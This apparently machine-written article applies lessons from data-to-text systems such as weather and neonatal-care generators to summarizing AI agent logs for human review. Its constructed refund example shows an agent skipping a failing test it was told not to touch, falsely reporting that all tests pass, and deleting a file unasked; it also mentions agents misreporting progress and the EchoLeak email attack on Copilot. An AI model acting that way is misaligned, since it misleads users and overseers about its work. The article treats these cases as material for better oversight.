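# Lessons from data-to-text generation for summarizing AI agent activity logs

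## Agent logs, data-to-text systems and the reviewer's problem

Data-to-text generation is the branch of language technology that turns non-prose records into prose. The records may be sensor readings, patient charts, match statistics or a machine's event log, and the prose may be a weather forecast, a nursing summary or a match report. It belongs to natural language generation, which van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, define broadly as the study of systems that put information into words. They note that some researchers exclude machine translation from the field because a translation program never has to decide what to say. A data-to-text system constantly has to decide which events to mention, a task researchers call content selection. An event is one meaningful happening in the raw record, such as "the tests ran and one failed".

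An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and takes many steps without a person directing each one. The software around it records each run. Many of these records are now too long for people to read, so reviewers ask another language model to summarize them. This is a data-to-text problem, or close to one, so forty years of work on generating forecasts and summarizing hospital charts may help the people who build and read these summaries.

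### What an agent log contains

An agent log, also called a trace, trajectory or transcript, is the time-ordered record of one agent run: instructions, the agent's messages and reasoning, its actions and their results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts a log's contents into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are whatever the agent has before it acts, including the task, the tools and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Execution is a loop in which the model writes a message, often after some reasoning, and the message usually calls a tool. The tool's result, or an error, goes back to the model, which writes the next message. The loop ends when the agent decides it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The output is the final submission and, in a test, its grading.

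The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes one such loop in a research update on its cybersecurity tests. Each message from the model could include hidden reasoning, plain-text commentary and a tool call. If the model wrote something without calling a tool, the software inserted a message under the user's name telling it to continue. A complete log also covers this surrounding software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says it should include the inputs and outputs of filters and parsing code, the activity of any second model that checks the first, and timestamps.

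The institute's update covers 6,390 logs from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Most were 100 to 800 messages long, and many exceeded 10,000 words. Logs in two 2026 studies are longer. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents, reports an average of 65,100 tokens per log (a token is a word or a piece of one) and attributes about three quarters of them to text returned by tools. Of the 1,170 research runs in *IdeaTrail* (2026), 98.5% exceed 64,000 tokens, counting the whole record, including formatting.

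*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger run, a single attempt at machine-learning research in which the agents generated almost 13 million tokens. The lead agent made 554 tool calls, and the 79 sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens. The software compacted the context eight times, condensing the earlier conversation to make room for more. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read it all.

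### Who reads the summaries

The most common reader is probably a user who gave an agent a task, did something else while it ran, and now has a few minutes to decide whether to accept the result.

Safety evaluators read agent logs because a test score doesn't show how the agent got it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fixes a bug may have understood the code, or it may have copied the patch from the project's history. Two agents can fail the same task, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of the code. The UK AI Security Institute found that about 30% of one model's logs were around 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in those logs were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The pass rate had counted these as failed attempts, although the model had never tried the tasks.

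After harm or a near miss, incident investigators have to reconstruct what happened and why. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes this task as single-incident causal analysis. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email draw private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public advisories described the attack, but Ezell and colleagues argue that to find out how the assistant came to comply, an investigator would need a log of the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the output.

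None of these readers has 650 hours, and Pilditch and colleagues observe that reviewers' time cannot grow in step with the volume of logs. Yet they are wary of the obvious remedy of having a language model interpret the logs, because it produces still more text to check and its mistakes can be hard to verify, which risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Their own tool links each label to the log turns behind it. Other researchers prefer to show the log visually. Desmond, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Trajectory Explorer*, built a visual browser for agent runs because the raw record is poorly suited to human oversight. Hospitals had also tried visual displays, and the results led some researchers towards text.

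### From weather forecasts to language models

Weather forecasting was an early operational use of data-to-text generation. FoG (Forecast Generator) was developed between 1985 and 1989 and entered regular use at Canadian weather offices in 1991–92. By 1994 it produced 40% of Canada's operational marine forecasts, and it wrote in both English and French (Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues, 1994, *Sublanguage Engineering in the FoG System*). Its builders chose at the start to leave out sentences that would have required deep meteorological reasoning, such as warnings of higher winds in fjords. Such sentences were rare in the archive of human forecasts, but some mattered a good deal for safety at sea, and over time the builders came under some pressure to include them.

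A later British system, SumTime-Mousam, drafted weather forecasts for North Sea oil rigs. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) reported that users seemed to prefer the system's forecasts to human ones, partly because the the program, unlike human forecasters, always used a word in the same sense.

Monitors in a neonatal intensive care unit could record up to ten variables every second, almost a million readings a day, and the screens plotted them all. Hunter, Gatt and colleagues (2008) report in *Using Natural Language Generation Technology to Improve Information Flows* that junior staff, who gave most of the immediate care, spent about 5% of their time looking at those screens. Their project, BabyTalk, generated text instead. Its prototype BT-45, described in *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care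 data*, turned about 45 minutes of signals and staff entries into a few paragraphs. Clinicians made decisions about as well with these as with the graphs, but less well than with texts written by human experts.

Hunter and colleagues give two sample texts about the same 45 minutes of one baby's care, one generated by a program and one written by clinicians. The program's text includes "successive desaturations down to 0", bruised skin and a successful re-intubation. The clinicians' text gives 20% as the lowest oxygen saturation and says that the baby was pale and unresponsive, which the program's text omits. A single text would also not have suited everyone on the ward, because parents, nurses and doctors need different information, as Gatt, Portet and colleagues (2009) stress. Users, evaluators and investigators likewise need different information from agent logs.

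All these systems relied largely on hand-written rules. The field adopted neural networks, which learn from examples, before they improved its accuracy. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) paired about 4,900 basketball reports with the statistics of each game, 628 records per game on average, and trained networks to write the reports from the numbers. The networks wrote fluently but were poor at choosing what to report, and a simple fill-in-the-blanks template beat them on some measures.

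According to Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, texts written by large language models are almost always readable and sometimes better than what a person would write, so evaluators now pay more attention to accuracy and omissions. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites evidence that accuracy is a problem. In a 2024 test of several small open models across five domains, 76 to 86% of the texts contained at least one factual or semantic error.

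Newer models do much better, and they make different errors. For *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), one author checked by hand the texts that an older model, T5-large, and a recent one, Nemotron-3-Ultra, wrote from the same 110 sets of facts. Ten of T5-large's texts contained hard errors, such as contradicting the data, but none of Nemotron-3-Ultra's did. Instead, 9 of Nemotron-3-Ultra's texts added details that the data did not support. The study's wider results suggest that such additions can be as slight as "county seat" where the data had only "largest city". Each set held only one to seven facts, whereas an agent log can hold thousands.

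### How the two problems compare

Agent logs are similar to neonatal charts. Machines write most of both, in chronological order, and both are far too long for a reader to take in. In both cases, someone has to make a decision, whether about a ventilator setting or a code change. *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems* (Gkatzia, 2016) already lists event logs alongside sensor readings as inputs to data-to-text systems.

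Both records are also noisy, partly because they contain artefacts, which are readings or log entries that come from the equipment or tooling and not from the thing under observation. A loose probe can send an oxygen reading to zero while the baby is fine. It is unclear from the two texts alone whether the zero in the BabyTalk sample was an artefact. The automatic messages in the UK AI Security Institute's logs are also artefacts. They appear under the user's name, but a summary that treated them as the user's wishes would be wrong.

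The range of possible events is harder to predict in agent logs than in monitor or basketball data. A monitor has a fixed set of channels. BabyTalk's builders could list the concepts they needed in advance, and planned for about 1,800; the basketball data has 39 types of record. Agents also have a fixed set of tools, with the same seven in every IdeaTrail run and five for the institute's agents, but one of those five was a command shell. Through a shell, an agent can run almost any program, or write a new one and run that. The output may be an error trace, a web page or somebody's email, so nobody can list the possible events beforehand. Hand-written rules therefore cover only the regular parts of a log, such as test counts and error codes, and a language model that can read text of any kind has to handle the rest.

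A second difference seems to matter more for anyone who has to trust the summary. A baby's heart monitor records only measurements, but an agent log is full of the agent's own account of itself, including its reasoning, running commentary and closing report. The UK AI Security Institute warns that some models are more prone than others to misreport progress, and Ezell and colleagues caution that the reasoning an agent writes down does not always match the process that led to its actions. Delegation adds to the problem. Transect classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, and Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that a sub-agent may have done something else.

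Discarding the agent's self-description would still be a mistake. Intentions often appear in the reasoning before any action reflects them, as Kirgis and colleagues note, and an evaluator looking for deception may find evidence of it nowhere else. The amount of self-description also varies widely. In the institute's tests, three models wrote commentaries with a median of nearly 1,000 characters per message, while another left more than three quarters of its commentaries empty. A talkative agent is more likely to mislead a summarizing program, because its log already contains a fluent summary written by the agent under review.

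### A constructed log, faithfulness and omission

The following log is an invented example. A user has a program that handles refunds, with 48 tests, which are small pieces of code that check whether the program works correctly.

1. The user asks the agent to make test_refund pass without changes to the tests.
2. The agent runs the tests: 1 of 48 fails.
3. The agent edits refund.py.
4. The agent runs the tests: 3 fail.
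5. The agent edits refund.py again.
6. The agent runs the tests: 1 fails.
7. A package install times out.
8. The retry works.
9. The agent marks the failing test as skipped.
10. The agent runs the tests: 47 pass, 1 is skipped.
11. The agent deletes backup/refund_old.py.
12. The agent reports: "Fixed the refund bug; all tests pass."

The agent made at least two mistakes here. It changed the tests, which the user had ruled out, by marking one as skipped, and it claimed more in its closing report than event 10 supports. The deletion in event 11 is harder to judge. Nobody asked for it, but a reviewer can't tell from the log whether anyone still needed the file.

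Those are errors by the agent, which are separate from errors in the summary. A summary is faithful if its source supports every statement in it. A summary that reads "three tests still fail" is unfaithful because it presents the result at event 4 as final, and the agent is not to blame for that. "The agent skipped the failing test and then reported that all tests pass" is a faithful summary of bad conduct. The awkward case is "the agent fixed the refund bug and all tests pass", which copies the agent's error and so makes it the summary's error too. Event 12 supports the statement that the agent made this claim, but not the claim itself.

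A faithful summary can still mislead the person who has to decide. "The agent edited refund.py twice, and no test failed in the final run" is true in every word, but it would have misled a user who relied on it to accept the code, because it omits something the user needed for that decision. What counts as an omission therefore depends on the reader. The user deciding whether to accept the work needs events 9 and 11 but not the time-out in event 7, whereas an evaluator who suspects a faulty test environment would look for event 7 first.

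## Building the summary in stages or with a single prompt

Someone who wants a summary of the refund log can paste all twelve events into a language model and get a fluent one in seconds with a single prompt. For most of the field's history, data-to-text researchers couldn't do this, so they split the job into steps and wrote a program for each. Researchers have only begun to test whether those steps are still worth building for agent logs.

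### Reiter's four stages

Earlier text generators mostly took their input from a knowledge base in which every entry already had a defined meaning. Hunter and colleagues point out that the places that most need automatic text rarely have such a knowledge base. A hospital ward, for example, has raw readings and staff entries. *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems* (Reiter, 2007) proposed a design for this messier input, with two stages that analyse the data and two that plan and write the text. The table follows Gkatzia's summary of the design, with examples from BabyTalk, the neonatal project, which used the same four stages.

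| Stage | Input | Output | Example from BabyTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal analysis | Raw readings | Patterns, trends and artefacts | Three drops in heart rate |
| Data interpretation | Patterns and staff entries | Higher-level events and the relations between them | A re-intubation; "A causes B" |
| Document planning | All events and relations | A document plan | A tree of the most important events |
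| Microplanning and realization | The document plan | Text | "The baby was re-intubated successfully." |

A document plan specifies which events to include and how to group and order them, before any sentences are written. BabyTalk made its plan by scoring events. Experts set some of the scores, so that a surgical operation was always included, and the program computed others, for instance from how long a pattern lasted.

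The twelve-line refund log is tidier than a real record. Event 10 might stand for a page of output from the test program, which signal analysis would have to reduce to "47 pass, 1 skipped". An agent log contains no signal in the engineering sense, so this stage consists of parsing. Code extracts the test counts, the edits, the deletion and the error messages, and flags the time-out at event 7 as a probable artefact.

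Data interpretation then connects the events. The time-out and the retry become one event, an install that worked the second time. One test failed at event 6 and none failed at event 10, but the agent did not change refund.py in between. It only skipped the failing test, which never passed. Comparing events 1, 9, 10 and 12 also reveals the two mistakes described earlier. No line of the log contains these conclusions, which are what the user most needs to know.

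For a user deciding whether to accept the code, document planning would keep events 1, 9, 10, 11 and 12, put the skipped test before the deletion, and drop the install. Microplanning divides the plan into sentences and picks the words, and realization produces the grammatical text:

> The failing test never passed. The agent marked it as skipped, although you had told it not to change the tests, and then reported that all tests pass. It also deleted backup/refund_old.py without being asked.

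If text generated in stages turned out to be wrong, a developer could check each stage's output to find the mistake. With a single prompt, the developer would have only the log and the final text to examine.

### Neural networks and the RotoWire reports

Neural networks made it possible to generate text without separate stages. In end-to-end generation, one model maps the data straight to text and handles every step implicitly, which van Miltenburg and Lin describe as a drastic simplification. The early results come from networks that nobody would use today, but they explain why researchers went back to planning.

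Wiseman and colleagues' 2017 basketball dataset is called RotoWire, after the source of its reports, which professionals wrote for fantasy-basketball fans. The best network in the study could either generate the next word or copy a value from the statistics, which should have helped keep the numbers right. To check, Wiseman and colleagues trained a second program to extract facts from each generated report and compared those facts with the data. About 72% of the network's facts were correct, compared with over 99% for the fill-in-the-blanks template. The template also mentioned 65% of the facts that the human writers had chosen, compared with 27% for the network, partly because it listed nearly four times as many facts.

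The network began one report with the Rockets losing by 26 points in Salt Lake City, but a few sentences later it wrote that they had out-rebounded themselves 49 to 49 and won at home.

The usual automatic metric at the time was BLEU, which measures how much a text's wording overlaps with that of a human-written text. The network scored about twice as high as the template, so a developer using BLEU alone would have picked the less accurate system.

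Planning came back the following year with *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018), which describes a neural system, also trained on RotoWire, that explicitly selects and orders the records and then writes from the resulting plan. The reasoning was that text is easier to generate once the overall order is settled, that people can inspect the plan, and that a plan is less likely to contain the same fact twice. The system did better than its competitors on both automatic scores and human ratings. Other planning networks followed, and some of this structure is now built into prompts. *Tree-of-Text* (2026), for example, arranges the prompting for sports reports as a tree.

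### Staged and direct generation with recent models

Faithfulness remains a central problem when large language models describe tables, according to *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026). Several other recent studies examine whether working in stages helps, though most test only part of the question.

A play-by-play record of a basketball game is a reasonable substitute for an agent log because it lists more than 450 events in order. In *Input Matters* (2025), language models summarized such games from unstructured text, rows and nested JSON, a format that labels every value. With unstructured text, a Llama model got players, actions and scores wrong, and wrote that a team "tie the game at 130–129" in one overtime period. With rows, it identified several events correctly but described a jump shot as a layup. With JSON, some plays were still in the wrong order. Structuring the record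 before the model reads it therefore seems to help, even without a planning stage, but it doesn't prevent ordering errors.

*Moneyball with LLMs* (2025) tested stages on the reverse task of turning sports text into tables. This task resembles log summarization because a summarizer also has to extract facts from a long text before it can report them. Every way of splitting the task beat a single prompt that asked the model to reason step by step, for all the models tested and for both cricket and basketball. The main difficulty seemed to be keeping track of many players at once, more than doing the arithmetic.

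In another experiment from the same study, GPT-4.1 filled in 89% of the cells about batsmen correctly from cricket commentary. The commentary included a short summary of a batsman's score whenever he was out. When the researchers hid those summaries, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 61%, and Gemini's fell from 86% to 49%. The models had relied on the summaries instead of adding up the play ball by ball. Agent summaries carry a similar risk, because a model could rely on the agent's closing report instead of working through the log.

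The evidence from this reverse task is mixed. On RotoWire, *LLM driven Text-to-Table Generation through Sub-Tasks Guidance and Iterative Refinement* (2025) reports better results from guided sub-tasks than from ordinary prompting. But in *Map&Make* (2025), which used the same basketball data, a staged method did worse than a single prompt. With GPT-4o and one worked example, 57% of the single prompt's table cells matched the reference exactly, against 45% for the staged method. *Map&Make* attributes the gap to extra columns, such as injury status and winning streaks, which the staged method added and was penalized for because the reference tables lacked them. That is plausible, but extra information can also be a fault in a summary for a busy reviewer.

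In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had a language model write a rule-based Python program that then generated texts without the model. On WebNLG, a collection of small sets of facts, the program's texts scored higher on BLEU and a related measure than texts the same model wrote directly. Given how BLEU ranked the RotoWire systems, these scores are weak evidence of accuracy. The practical advantages are clearer, because the program runs on a single ordinary processor and a person can read its rules. Like any set of rules, such a program would cover only the regular parts of agent logs.

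Only some of this work deals with agents. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) summarized the behaviour of agents that learn from rewards to act in simple game worlds. Hand-written rules turned each observation and move into a caption, such as "pick up the key", and GPT-4 Turbo described the agent's overall strategy from the captions. In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred these summaries to selected demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. The study compared text with demonstrations, so it can't show whether the captioning stage helped.

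### A staged pipeline for agent logs

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) compared staged and direct summaries of the same agent logs. Their staged pipeline first builds a structured report of events and evidence, with pointers into the log, and then writes prose from that report alone.

The pipeline first converts the log, whatever format the agent's software used, into a single sequence of steps and labels each observation as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. It separates tool inputs from tool outputs because the agent writes the inputs, while the outputs come from its environment.

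A language model then splits the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to check separately. For the refund log, the requirements would be that test_refund passes and that the tests stay unchanged. In the experiment, the model wrote the whole list from the user's request at the start.

The next stage is extraction. At each step, the model looks at the information available so far and the agent's next action. For each requirement, it suggests whether the agent is acting as if the requirement has been met, and identifies any evidence in the log that it has. Every suggestion must point to a specific place in the log. In the refund example, the agent treats test_refund as passing in its closing report, but the test output at event 10 doesn't support that.

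Ordinary code rejects any proposal whose pointer leads to a missing entry or the wrong kind of entry, such as the agent's own reflection offered as evidence from the environment. A requirement without a valid pointer stays open. The pipeline can also check whether the cited passage implies what the proposal claims, because a pointer can lead to a real line that doesn't support the claim. Code then compares the agent's apparent belief with the evidence and labels any mismatch.

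The last component, the constrained narrator, is a language model that receives the structured report and may refer only to items in it. It explains each step and writes an overall summary. In Reiter's terms, the pipeline has an elaborate data interpretation stage but no separate document planning stage, so the narrator also selects the content of the overall summary.

Vineis and colleagues ran the pipeline on 548 logs from three question-answering agents. They built two of the agents, one that alternates between reasoning and using tools and another that plans, acts and then reflects. Both worked on 116 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. The third agent's 116 logs came from TRAIL, a public collection based on the same GAIA questions.

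For each log, the full pipeline was compared with two alternatives. In one, the model filled in the entire structured report from a single prompt, and the same narrator turned it into prose. In the other, the model wrote the narrative directly from the log. For 32 of the logs, a human annotator built a structured report by hand, without relying on either machine version, and people rated the narratives.

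| | Full pipeline | Single-prompt report, same narrator | Direct narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of structured report (0 to 1) | 0.816 | 0.061 | none produced |
| Narratives people rejected as unfaithful | 0 of 32 | 4 of 31 | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Narratives people rated as complete | 94% | 48% | 73% |
| Narratives people rated as good overall | 97% | 55% | 31% |

The pipeline's reports scored highest on the logs of the two agents that Vineis and colleagues had built, averaging 0.904 and 0.842. They averaged 0.644 on the TRAIL logs, which mostly record the agent's reasoning and show no explicit tool calls, so the pipeline had less of the tool evidence it depends on.

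### How much of the gap comes from the stages

The gap between 0.816 and 0.061 is so large partly because the scoring was very strict. The score is the share of entries in the human's report that the machine's report matched, where each entry covers one requirement at one step. Vineis and colleagues counted an entry as wrong if anything in it was wrong, including the agent's apparent belief, the evidence, the pointer, the change since the previous step and the mismatch label. If an entry had five such fields and the model got each right 80% of the time, independently, only about a third of its entries would count as correct. The pipeline also works out the changes and labels in code, whereas with the single prompt the model had to work them out itself.

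The ratings of the narratives are a better guide. The single-prompt reports scored close to zero, and 74% scored exactly zero. Yet people rejected as unfaithful only 4 of the 31 narratives based on these reports, so the reports must have contained a good deal of usable information.

People rejected direct narratives much more often, 12 times out of 26. Some of that difference may come from cleaning up the log, which would be unsurprising given *Input Matters*. The direct prompt contained the original log, while the single-prompt report started from the normalized one. Giving the direct prompt the normalized log too would test the later stages more fairly.

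The direct method also failed to produce any narrative for 99 of the 548 logs, even with up to 20 attempts each, while the pipeline never failed. Vineis and colleagues attribute at least some of these failures to prompts of more than 250,000 tokens, which were too long for the free Gemini plan they used, so a paid plan might have avoided many of them. They left failed cases out of the quality ratings, which probably raised the direct method's ratings, since failures were more common on longer and more complex logs.

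The human ratings cover only 12 different questions, because the 32 logs include several agents' attempts at the same questions. An LLM judge (a language model used to rate texts) also favoured the full pipeline on the larger set of logs, but it gave higher ratings than the human raters did.

Question answering suits this design because the question largely determines the requirements. A coding request may not cover everything the agent does. In the refund log, the deletion of backup/refund_old.py is unrelated to either requirement. The structured report would still list the deletion as an action, but no requirement would change status and no mismatch label would appear, so the narrator could easily omit it. Vineis and colleagues expect the framework to work on other tasks and plan to test it on them. A good first test would be whether the summaries include actions that nobody asked for.

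### Whether stronger models would close the gap

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, ran two of the three agents, did the extraction and wrote every report and narrative. Using the same model throughout makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well a better model would do with a single prompt.

It would very likely do better. In the hand-checked comparison described earlier, which used only a few facts per text, a recent model made none of the hard errors that an older one had made. Direct generation can also improve without a larger model. Song and colleagues trained models of about 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on texts that a larger model had written. Without a planning stage, these models beat a much larger one on two of five kinds of data and roughly matched it on the other three.

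Splitting the task helped every model in the cricket and basketball tests, including GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are all old models now. As models improve, splitting will probably add less faithfulness, perhaps very little on logs of a few dozen steps. This is less certain for logs of several hundred steps, because models given a single prompt struggled to keep track of many things at once.

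However good the model is, building the summary in stages makes the findings easier to check. A reviewer can follow a pointer for each finding in a structured report, but has no quick way to tell whether a direct summary is correct. A simpler design might provide some of the same benefit, with a single prompt that asks for a pointer for every statement and ordinary code that checks whether each pointer leads to the right kind of entry. Unfortunately, Vineis and colleagues did not include that combination in their comparison, although it is probably the first thing a developer would try.

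### What stages cost

Building the summary in stages loses detail. If the code that parses test results has fields for passes and failures but none for skipped tests, event 10 becomes "47 pass, 0 fail", and no later stage can recover the skipped test, however good the model that writes the prose. A single prompt would at least have contained the original line. Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. People rated 73% of the direct narratives as complete, but only 48% of those written from single-prompt reports, because the narrator could not include what the report had left out.

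Errors in one stage also carry over to the next. Raters found 90% of the narratives based on single-prompt reports at least partly faithful to those reports, even though the reports themselves were poor. Checking the narrative against the structured report therefore won't catch errors in the report, which has to be checked against the log.

More rounds of correction don't reliably fix this. In *LLM driven Text-to-Table Generation through Sub-Tasks Guidance and Iterative Refinement*, asking the model to reconsider one cell at a time often produced a more accurate value. But the paper warns that repeated refinement can introduce noise, so a developer has to decide when to stop.

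Casamayor's teaching slides, *Content Determination*, separate decisions about what to say, which depend on the domain, from decisions about wording, which depend on the language. The domain-dependent part is hard to reuse because domains and input formats vary widely. Normalizing agent logs eases this problem and let one pipeline handle three agents, but someone still has to write a converter for each new log format and update it when the agent's software changes.

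The pipeline also takes more compute to run, because the model has to do an extraction at every step. The machine-learning run described earlier, in which the lead agent made 554 tool calls, would need at least 554 extractions, not counting those for its 79 sub-agents. An incident investigator might well find that worthwhile, but a user approving a one-line bug fix probably wouldn't.

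## Turning raw records into events and marking their source

A program has to turn the raw record into events before it can choose what to report, and any mistake it makes in this step carries through to the final text. Researchers worked out how to do this on weather data and hospital charts, and much of what they learned about trends, false readings and gaps applies to agent logs. But an agent writes part of its own log, which is a problem those researchers never faced.

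### Reducing readings to trends

A forecaster with a day of wind predictions doesn't list every value. Sripada, Reiter and colleagues, in *Exploiting a parallel TEXT*, studied a collection of 1,045 marine forecasts alongside the numbers behind them and found that forecasters picked values that represented trends. Their program, SumTime-Mousam, finds trends by segmentation, which replaces a long series of readings with a few straight lines and limits how far any line can stray from the data. Keogh, Chu and colleagues, in *An Online Algorithm for Segmenting Time Series*, set out the version that SumTime used, known as bottom-up segmentation:

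1. Join neighbouring readings in pairs, so that n readings give n/2 short lines.
2. For each pair of adjacent lines, calculate the error of a single line in place of both.
3. Merge the pair with the smallest error, then recalculate the errors for its neighbours.
4. Repeat until the smallest error reaches the chosen limit.

One of several ways to measure the error, and a simple one, is to draw a line from the first reading to the last and take the largest vertical gap, max |xₜ − lₜ|, where xₜ is the reading at time t and lₜ is the height of the line at that time.

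The same collection includes these predicted wind speeds for oil fields east of Shetland on 25 October 2000:

| Hour | 00 | 03 | 06 | 09 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind (knots) | 12 | 11 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 20 |

The method starts with four lines: 12 to 11, 18 to 16, 15 to 15 and 18 to 20. Merging the first two would give a line from 12 to 16 that passes through 14.7 at 06:00, where the reading is 18, so the error is 3.3 knots. Merging the middle two gives an error of 1.0, and merging the last two gives 1.7. The middle pair has the smallest error, so the method replaces it with one line from 18 to 15. Merging that line with its left neighbour would give an error of 4.8, and merging it with its right neighbour would give 4.2.

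If the limit is 2 knots, the method stops there, and the three remaining lines could become "about 12 knots at first, 18 by 06:00 and easing to 15, then rising to 20 in the evening". If the limit is 5 knots, it keeps merging until one line is left, and the text becomes "rising from 12 to 20 knots". The wind on that line is about 14 knots at 06:00, although the prediction was 18. The human forecaster kept the change and wrote 12–16 knots, then 16–20 in the morning.

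The choice of limit can make a text wrong as well as vague. *Summarizing Neonatal Time Series Data*, another SumTime study by Sripada, Reiter and colleagues, presents two texts generated from the same three hours of a baby's blood pressure. With a limit of 10, the program reported that the pressure was stable around 30 until 04:23, rose to 41 over the next 28 minutes and then fell to 34. With a limit of 30, it reported only that the pressure was stable around 30 throughout. A doctor who described the same data thought that a pressure of 30 was inadequate and suspected that staff had started dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, just before the rise. The higher limit therefore removed what was probably the baby's response to treatment.

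Experts can't always supply the right rule either. The SumTime team asked a forecaster to think aloud while writing, and he suggested picking the next value that differed from the last one by at least five knots. For a wind that rises steadily from 5 knots to 13 by midnight, this rule picks 10 knots at 15:00, so the resulting text puts the end of the rise in mid-afternoon. Segmentation did better in an evaluation, and the forecaster eventually agreed with the result. Developers who ask reviewers how they read agent logs should expect some answers like his and check them against what the reviewers actually do.

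Agent logs contain fewer numerical series, but test results are one of them. In the refund log, the number of failing tests goes 1, 3, 1, 0. A straight line from 1 to 0 differs from these values by at most 2.3 tests, so a program that allows an error that large would write that failures fell from one to none, leaving out the damage done by the first edit. A more serious problem is that the final zero doesn't show that the failing test was fixed. The agent had switched that test off, so the count dropped to zero for much the same reason that an oxygen reading does when the probe comes loose. Fitting the line more closely wouldn't reveal this, so the program has to keep the number of skipped tests next to the number of failures.

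Keogh and colleagues compared three methods on ten very different data sets. The sliding window, which processes readings as they arrive, generally did worst because it can't use later readings. It is still popular in medicine, where staff have to monitor patients live. A program that summarizes a finished agent run can use the whole log, but one that reports on an agent still at work has to describe a failed test before anyone knows whether the next edit will fix it, so its early reports will sometimes need correcting.

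### Artefacts

Taking a blood sample from a newborn or handling the baby disturbs the readings, so the SumTime program removed such artefacts before looking for trends. One filter removed impossible values, and another replaced each reading with the median of the readings around it, which removes isolated spikes. An expert told Sripada and colleagues that the cleaned data reflect the baby's true condition, but that a separate summary of the artefacts could also be useful for showing how the baby reacts to being handled.

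Leaving artefacts out of a summary can make the remaining text confusing, as happened with the later BT-45 prototype. *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, by Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, describes a case in which a blood-oxygen sensor reading reached 19 kilopascals, an implausibly high value. BT-45 correctly treated this as an artefact and did not mention it. Its text therefore reported a sudden decrease to 8.1 followed by a sudden decrease to 9.3, which made no sense to the clinicians who read it.

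In that case, the right response was to adjust the monitoring equipment. Reiter and colleagues scored clinicians by the share of appropriate actions they chose minus the share of inappropriate ones. When the equipment needed attention, clinicians scored 0.22 with BT-45's texts and 0.59 with texts by human experts. The human text for this case mentioned the spikes and "several episodes of artefact", while BT-45 mentioned one spike and no artefacts. If the baby had needed treatment, ignoring sensor problems would have been correct, so a fixed rule for dropping them was bound to fail some readers.

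An agent-log program should therefore label artefacts and keep them, since some readers will need entries like the time-out at event 7. Labelling artefacts is harder in agent logs. A permission error can look like tooling noise when it shows that the agent tried to open a file it wasn't allowed to read. A filter for "harmless errors" could remove the entries that a safety evaluator is looking for.

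### Grouping low-level events

Event abstraction replaces several low-level events with one higher-level event. The ward record behind one BT-45 text shows three attempts to insert a venous line, a thin tube into a vein, at 13:53, 13:58 and 14:08. The line was removed after each attempt, at 13:57, 14:00 and 14:09. BT-45 grouped these six entries into a single event, a failed line insertion lasting from 13:53 to 14:09. The text included the phrase "3 failed attempts to insert a peripheral venous line".

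The grouping both adds and removes information. None of the six entries contains the word "failed". BT-45 inferred the failure from the removal that followed each attempt, using a store of medical concepts that included this kind of procedure. But the text omits that the procedure took 16 minutes and that staff lowered the baby's oxygen supply between the second and third attempts.

Events 2 to 10 of the refund log can be grouped in the same way:

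| Log entries | Higher-level event | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2–6 | Two edits to refund.py did not fix the failing test | The first edit raised the number of failures from 1 to 3 |
| 7–8 | A package install worked on the second try | The time-out |
| 9–10 | The agent skipped the failing test, and the other 47 passed | Nothing the user needs |
| 2–10 | The agent did not fix the test and skipped it instead | Both edits are still in refund.py |

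The last row is short and accurate, but it could mislead the user. BT-45's failed procedure ended with no line in place, whereas the agent's failed repair left two edits in the code. A user who reads only that the agent skipped the test may assume that refund.py is unchanged.

Copying BT-45's rule would do more harm. BT-45 classified the whole procedure by the result of the last attempt, which is sensible for a venous line. A similar rule for software might match a failing test followed by edits and then a run with no failures, and it would classify events 2 to 10 as a successful repair. To avoid this, the rule would have to check that the test that failed at the start passes at the end.

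Developers can write such rules for common patterns like repeated edits and test runs. A language model has to group the rest, and it is probably prone to copying the agent's own name for the work, such as "fixed the refund bug". With either method, each higher-level event should keep pointers to the original entries so that readers can see what it contains.

### Filling gaps in the record

Hospital records have gaps because busy people enter much of the data by hand. In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe another BabyTalk program, which summarized a nurse's twelve-hour shift from the ward's electronic records. If nobody had entered the time of an intubation, BT-Nurse estimated it from the hourly ventilation observations.

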